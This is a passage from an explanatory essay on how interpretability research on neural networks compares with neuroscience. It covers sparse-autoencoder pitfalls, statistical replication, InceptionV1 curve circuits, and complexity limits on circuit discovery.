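These baselines are partly trained. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a learned component 0.6 times its length, and the rest of the autoencoder trains normally. But the small differences show that the usual scores hardly depend on whether the dictionary's directions were free to match the model's own. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance.

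### Labels and the examples that suggested them

Labelling a feature can be circular too. Suppose a researcher reads the ten passages that activate a feature most, sees that all ten concern sport, and labels the feature "sport". The researcher chose the label to fit those ten passages, so a fair test needs new ones, including some that activate the feature weakly and some about sport, whether or not they activate it.

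One feature from Heap and colleagues' untrained model shows how an automatic description can go wrong. The feature responded to the word "trainers", and the passages that activated it most were about tennis coaches, medical training devices and running shoes. Its description mentioned people who train others, units of measurement and technical abbreviations. Testing it on passages about coaches that don't use the word "trainers" would help show that it responds to the word and not the idea.

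### Cheap replication and countless comparisons

A neuroscientist might need months to collect each new dataset, but interpretability researchers can usually run a network on as much new text as they like. They therefore have little excuse for measuring an effect with the same data they used to select it. Suppose they test 34 million features for a link to some concept, at p < 0.001, and no link exists. About 34,000 features will pass by chance. If they test those on new text, about 34 will pass again, and a third test on more new text will probably leave none.

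The same convenience encourages researchers to try more analyses. Twenty layers, five measures and four sets of prompts give 400 combinations, of which about 20 will be significant at the 5% level by chance. A researcher who tries them informally may not remember how many they tried. If researchers reuse the same test data after each revision, it also gradually becomes selection data, much as tuning a simulation on the real wiring favours that wiring.

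Large datasets also make trivial effects statistically significant. With a million independent inputs, a correlation of 0.003 has a p-value of about 0.003, although it explains less than 0.001% of the variance. Researchers therefore need to report the size of an effect and compare it with a suitable null model.

Testing on new text can't expose every false discovery. A random network's "trainers" feature will respond to "trainers" in any text, so it will replicate. New text also doesn't show whether another autoencoder would find the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Hu and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual features varied between separately trained autoencoders, while the subspaces they occupied were reproducible.

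## What full access to a network changes

Easy replication is one of several advantages that interpretability researchers have over neuroscientists. Olah listed six in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. Researchers can record every unit's response to any number of inputs and read every weight. When a network repeats a unit thousands of times, they need to study only one copy. They can also construct inputs that excite a unit, make exact changes to any part of the network, and all work on the same network. Olah wanted interpretability researchers to exploit these advantages "as ruthlessly as possible", because after decades of research neuroscientists had only begun to understand the brain.

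### Olah's six advantages

Researchers who can record every unit without noise avoid the biased samples and noise ceilings of V1 studies. If they need more data, they can return to the same units, which haven't changed. But they still have to choose the inputs. Although Bolukbasi and colleagues could record BERT's unit 221 perfectly, its apparent meaning depended on where the input sentences came from.

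A network's weights give the signs and strengths of its connections, which a connectome omits, but they don't show what those connections mean. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program, which is complete and exact but very hard to read. Someone who reverse-engineers such a program has to work out which parts of memory hold which variables. The equivalent step in a network is finding the features, which superposition makes difficult because features don't correspond one-to-one with units.

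Repeated weights help most in convolutional networks, where each unit has many copies that differ only in the part of the image they respond to. Olah estimates that this reduces the number of distinct units in early vision at least 10,000-fold. By his figures, human V1 has about 150 million neurons, while early vision in InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct units, few enough to study individually. A transformer reuses its weights at every position in a text, but a large language model still has millions of distinct units.

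Researchers can construct an input that excites a unit by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the unit's activation. This method, called feature visualisation, helps separate the features that cause a unit to activate from those that only appear alongside them. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might detect only fur or a snout. If the constructed image contains a whole head with the eyes and snout in the right places, the unit probably detects heads, because the procedure added each element to raise the activation.

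However, researchers usually constrain the procedure to produce recognisable images, and the constraints affect what appears. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that such images can look convincing but have little to do with the computation they are supposed to explain. The method is also harder to use on language models, because a word can't change gradually the way a pixel's brightness can.

Exact edits allow specific predictions. When Olah's group removed a unit that detects the heads and necks of animals facing right, InceptionV1 misclassified those animals. This specific error is more informative than a general drop in accuracy, which many kinds of damage could cause. Olah also cites an experiment by Hilton and colleagues, who made a game-playing network blind to one enemy while leaving its other abilities intact. But an exact edit doesn't guarantee a clear result, because later components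 may compensate for it.

Sharing one network lets researchers build on each other's findings. Olah's colleagues all knew that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars, whereas a neuroscientist can't usually study the neuron that another laboratory recorded. But copies of a network can differ. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) reports that a PyTorch version of the network contained small errors in one normalisation step that significantly changed its behaviour. Developers of many leading language models keep the weights private, so outside researchers can't examine them.

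### The hand-written curve detectors

The best early demonstration of these advantages concerns ten units in InceptionV1 that each detect curves at a different orientation. The network's first units detect edges, later ones combine edges into lines and rough curves, and the curve detectors combine those.

The weights show how the last step works. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation, and the strongest positive weights lie along the curve. Suppose a simplified detector takes input from three positions. It adds 1 for each line that matches the curve at that position, subtracts 1 for each line at the wrong angle, and has a bias of −2. A curve matches at all three positions, so the activation is 3 − 2 = 1. A straight line matches at only one position and has the wrong angle at the other two, so the sum is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 and the activation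 is zero.

Olah's group tested this account by writing a replacement. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers from the group's understanding of the algorithm, instead of copying the trained weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that the hand-written units responded to synthetic curves much as the originals did, across a range of orientations and curvatures. They also spliced the replacement into a model.

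Generating a working curve circuit from a short description is much better evidence of understanding than a simulation that copies every part, like that of the microprocessor. The original circuit has about 50,000 weights. Much of the reduction comes from symmetry, since the same rule, rotated, describes all ten curve detectors and many of the units that supply their input.

The replacement handled colour and texture less well than the original. Olah and colleagues had also acknowledged that they didn't understand the role of many of the smaller weights. Such weights can matter together, since 200 inputs with weights of 0.01 can contribute as much as two inputs with weights of 1. The replacement's similar responses to synthetic curves also don't guarantee that the whole network will classify photographs as well as it did before.

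Curve detectors were easy to look for because researchers already expected a vision network to have them. The same methods also revealed units that nobody had predicted, such as high-low frequency detectors. These respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which seems to help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

In 2020 Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of early vision. He also said nobody understood any non-trivial network, and proposed fully understanding just one as a challenge. In 2025, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* still called for more work to understand the network "on a zoomed out scale".

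Researchers have since explained parts of other networks. Wang and colleagues (2023), cited by Hu and colleagues, found a group of attention heads that identifies the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* searched AlexNet for the connections needed to recognise each of 1,000 categories. A median of 5% of the connections was enough to keep 85% of the full network's score on the study's own measure. The search locates a circuit for each category, but explaining the circuit would also require working out what its connections compute.

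### Three descriptions of the same curves

Researchers with complete access to InceptionV1 have still described its curve detection in three ways. Olah's group described single units that detect curves. Gorton used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that seemed to be missing among the units. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues argue that the units and the autoencoder's features are both fragments of one continuous feature.

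Suppose a network represents a curve's orientation θ by two activations, cos θ and sin θ. As the curve rotates, the activations trace a circle. A detector for orientation α could compute

cos θ cos α + sin θ sin α = cos(θ − α)

and respond only when the result exceeds 0.9. It would then respond to curves within about 26° of α, and seven such detectors would cover the whole circle. A researcher who looked at one detector at a time would find seven features, although two numbers contain all the information.

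Fel and colleagues changed the sparse autoencoder to look for such structures. Their version groups the dictionary's directions into blocks and lets only a few blocks be active at once, but activity can vary freely within an active block. The overall size of a block's activity shows how strongly the feature is present, and the pattern of activity shows which version is present, such as a curve at a particular orientation.

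A single block stayed active for curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues allowed it 16 dimensions, but three periodic patterns accounted for 89% of its variance. The largest repeats every 360°, the second every 180° and the third every 120°. The 180° pattern may explain why some of the network's units respond similarly to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180°.

Fel and colleagues also argue that blocks give a shorter description. Specifying which ten of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits. If each block contains four directions, an ordinary autoencoder has to specify the same 40 directions separately from a list of 4,000, which takes about 319 bits. For DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions overall, even after counting the bits needed to encode the values and the errors.

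A shorter description of the activations may not better explain how the network uses them. Later layers receive each curve unit's output separately, so a researcher would have to intervene on the units as a group to find out whether those layers use them as one feature. The best description may also depend on the question. Someone who wants to know why InceptionV1 missed a curve at one angle may learn more from a single unit than from the whole group.

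### What access removes and what it leaves

Full access solves most problems of measurement, but it leaves problems of interpretation.

| Difficulty in animals | In a network with full access |
|---|---|
| Noisy recordings and unrecorded neurons | Removed |
| Unknown signs and strengths of connections | Removed |
| Lesions that damage the wrong cells | Removed |
| Slow replication and few null tests | Much easier |
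| Choosing the unit of analysis | Remains |
| Moving from causal relevance to causal role | Remains, but more experiments are possible |
| Results that depend on the chosen inputs | Remains |
| Deciding what counts as an explanation | Remains |

Evidence is mixed on whether to analyse a network one unit at a time. Hu and colleagues cite prefrontal cortex recordings from which researchers could still decode task information after excluding the neurons individually selective for it. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to its importance for the task. But Bau and colleagues (2020) found interpretable single units in a network and changed its behaviour by manipulating them. Whether single units are the right choice can therefore depend on the function being studied.

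What counts as an explanation also depends on its purpose. Fel and colleagues gradually degraded DINOv3's activations and measured how well simple probes could still use them. Probes for classifying images and outlining objects worked almost as well with only about 80% of the variance, but estimating depth required about 90%. An explanation that captures 80% of the variance could therefore be adequate for what the model recognises but not for how it represents distance. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes judging explanations in interpretability by a set of explanatory virtues, since accuracy alone doesn't make an explanation good.

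### Doubts about the aim

The microprocessor study warns that full access may not be enough, since Jonas and Kording had it and their methods still didn't reveal how the chip worked. But they deliberately limited themselves to neuroscience's usual methods. The curve researchers read the weights and built a replacement for the circuit, which is closer to what an engineer would do with the chip. Their success suggests that the choice of methods was part of the problem in the microprocessor study, although a small vision circuit is far simpler than a language model.

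Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that the methods will ever scale. They compare large models to other complex systems, whose behaviour people can't usually reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They also question whether anyone could compress such a model into an explanation a person can understand. A model with 500 billion two-byte weights occupies a terabyte, and reading them at one per second would take almost 16,000 years.

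Researchers could describe the curve circuit's 50,000 weights briefly because the same pattern recurs at different angles. Language has no obvious equivalent of rotation, so circuits in language models may be harder to summarize. Superposition adds to the difficulty because one weight may take part in many unrelated computations.

Artificial networks also lack fixed cell types like the fly's T4 cells, which experimenters can find again in every animal. When developers train a new language model, its units have no labels showing which ones do the same job as units in the old model. Some knowledge carries over, since Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, but researchers still have to identify the corresponding units in each new model.

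Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, propose explaining a network by its objective, architecture and learning rule, which are much simpler than the trained network. A programmer can write the code that trains an image classifier in fewer than 100 lines, while the trained classifier has millions of weights. Neuroscientists could similarly study how brains develop and learn instead of cataloguing what each neuron does.

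Researchers who train a network already know these things, so this kind of explanation is available from the start. It can show why a network became good at a task, but often not how a particular network performs it. For example, Lappalainen and colleagues' 50 fly models learned different solutions despite having the same wiring, task and learning rule. Similarly, knowing how a developer trained a language model usually won't reveal why the model gave a particular wrong answer.

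### Are circuit problems too hard to solve?

A different objection comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A network with 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, or about 10³⁰, so a researcher can't find a circuit by testing them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the search are intractable, meaning that no method can solve them quickly for every network unless a widely believed mathematical conjecture is false. Full access doesn't remove this limit, because the proofs already assume that the searcher has the whole network.

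The difficulty arises because a network can represent any logical formula. With inputs of 0 and 1, a ReLU unit that computes max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and a unit that computes 1 − x reverses its input. Combining these two kinds of unit is enough to build any formula. Finding out whether any input makes the network output 1 is then the same as finding out whether the formula can ever be true, a famously hard problem.

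Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) proved in *Hard to Explain* that many questions about networks remain just as hard in the worst case when the inputs must come from the kind of data the network is meant to handle. In *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021) found a question that is hard even for decision trees, which people usually consider interpretable. The question is about inputs whose classification doesn't change when any single feature changes.

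These proofs show that no fast method can succeed on every network, but training may rarely produce the networks on which fast methods fail. People routinely solve practical problems, such as scheduling, that are intractable in the worst case. Fel and colleagues needed to find the best set of active blocks, which is also intractable in general. On artificial data with known features, their approximate methods recovered 93 to 97% of the variance in each feature, close to the practical maximum of 99%. An ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%.

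The artificial data matched the assumptions behind the blocks, so real networks may be harder. Without a guarantee, a researcher who finds no circuit also can't tell whether the search missed one. This matters most when someone wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism. Some researchers therefore look for easier questions that are still useful. Adolfi and colleagues proved that some more modest searches are tractable, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

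### Current positions

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now chooses practical safety problems and judges methods by measurable progress on them, even if the methods leave much of the model unexplained. With this approach, the team doesn't have to decide what a complete explanation would be, but success on a test problem may not carry over to the situation that matters.

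Olah remains more ambitious. In his 2026 talk at Cosyne, he told neuroscientists that there were "two to three years" left to influence the impact of AI, according to ccli, who relied partly on notes because Olah had asked the organisers not to post the talk online. ccli answered "No" to the question of whether a neuroscientist could understand the radio or the microprocessor, but "Maybe?" for a chatbot.

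Olah argues that failure to reverse-engineer language models would be a bad sign for neuroscience, which is reasonable but not conclusive. Brains are harder to measure than language models, but their fixed cell types and repeated anatomy could make some of their circuits easier to interpret once researchers have the measurements.

Hu and colleagues focus on what researchers can infer from their results. They propose five principles, along with a general warning that every result depends on how researchers measure it. Applied to the curve detectors, the principles lead to questions like these:

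| Principle | Question about the curve detectors |
|---|---|
| Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis | Are there ten detectors or one continuous feature? |
| Distinguish information that is present from information that is used | Do later layers use the curve's orientation? |
| Distinguish causal relevance from causal role | Does changing a detector have the specific effects that the proposed algorithm predicts? |
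| Work out how the roles depend on one another | Which line detectors does each curve detector need? |
| Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the unit | Do other networks use the same algorithm with different units? |

Researchers don't have to answer these questions in order, and one study may answer only some of them. Answering the last question can lead them back to the first. Tigges and colleagues (2024) and Merullo and colleagues (2024), both cited by Hu and colleagues, found that the algorithms in language models stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes even when the components that carried them out changed. An explanation of the algorithm may therefore be useful for a new model even if a list of the old model's components is obsolete.
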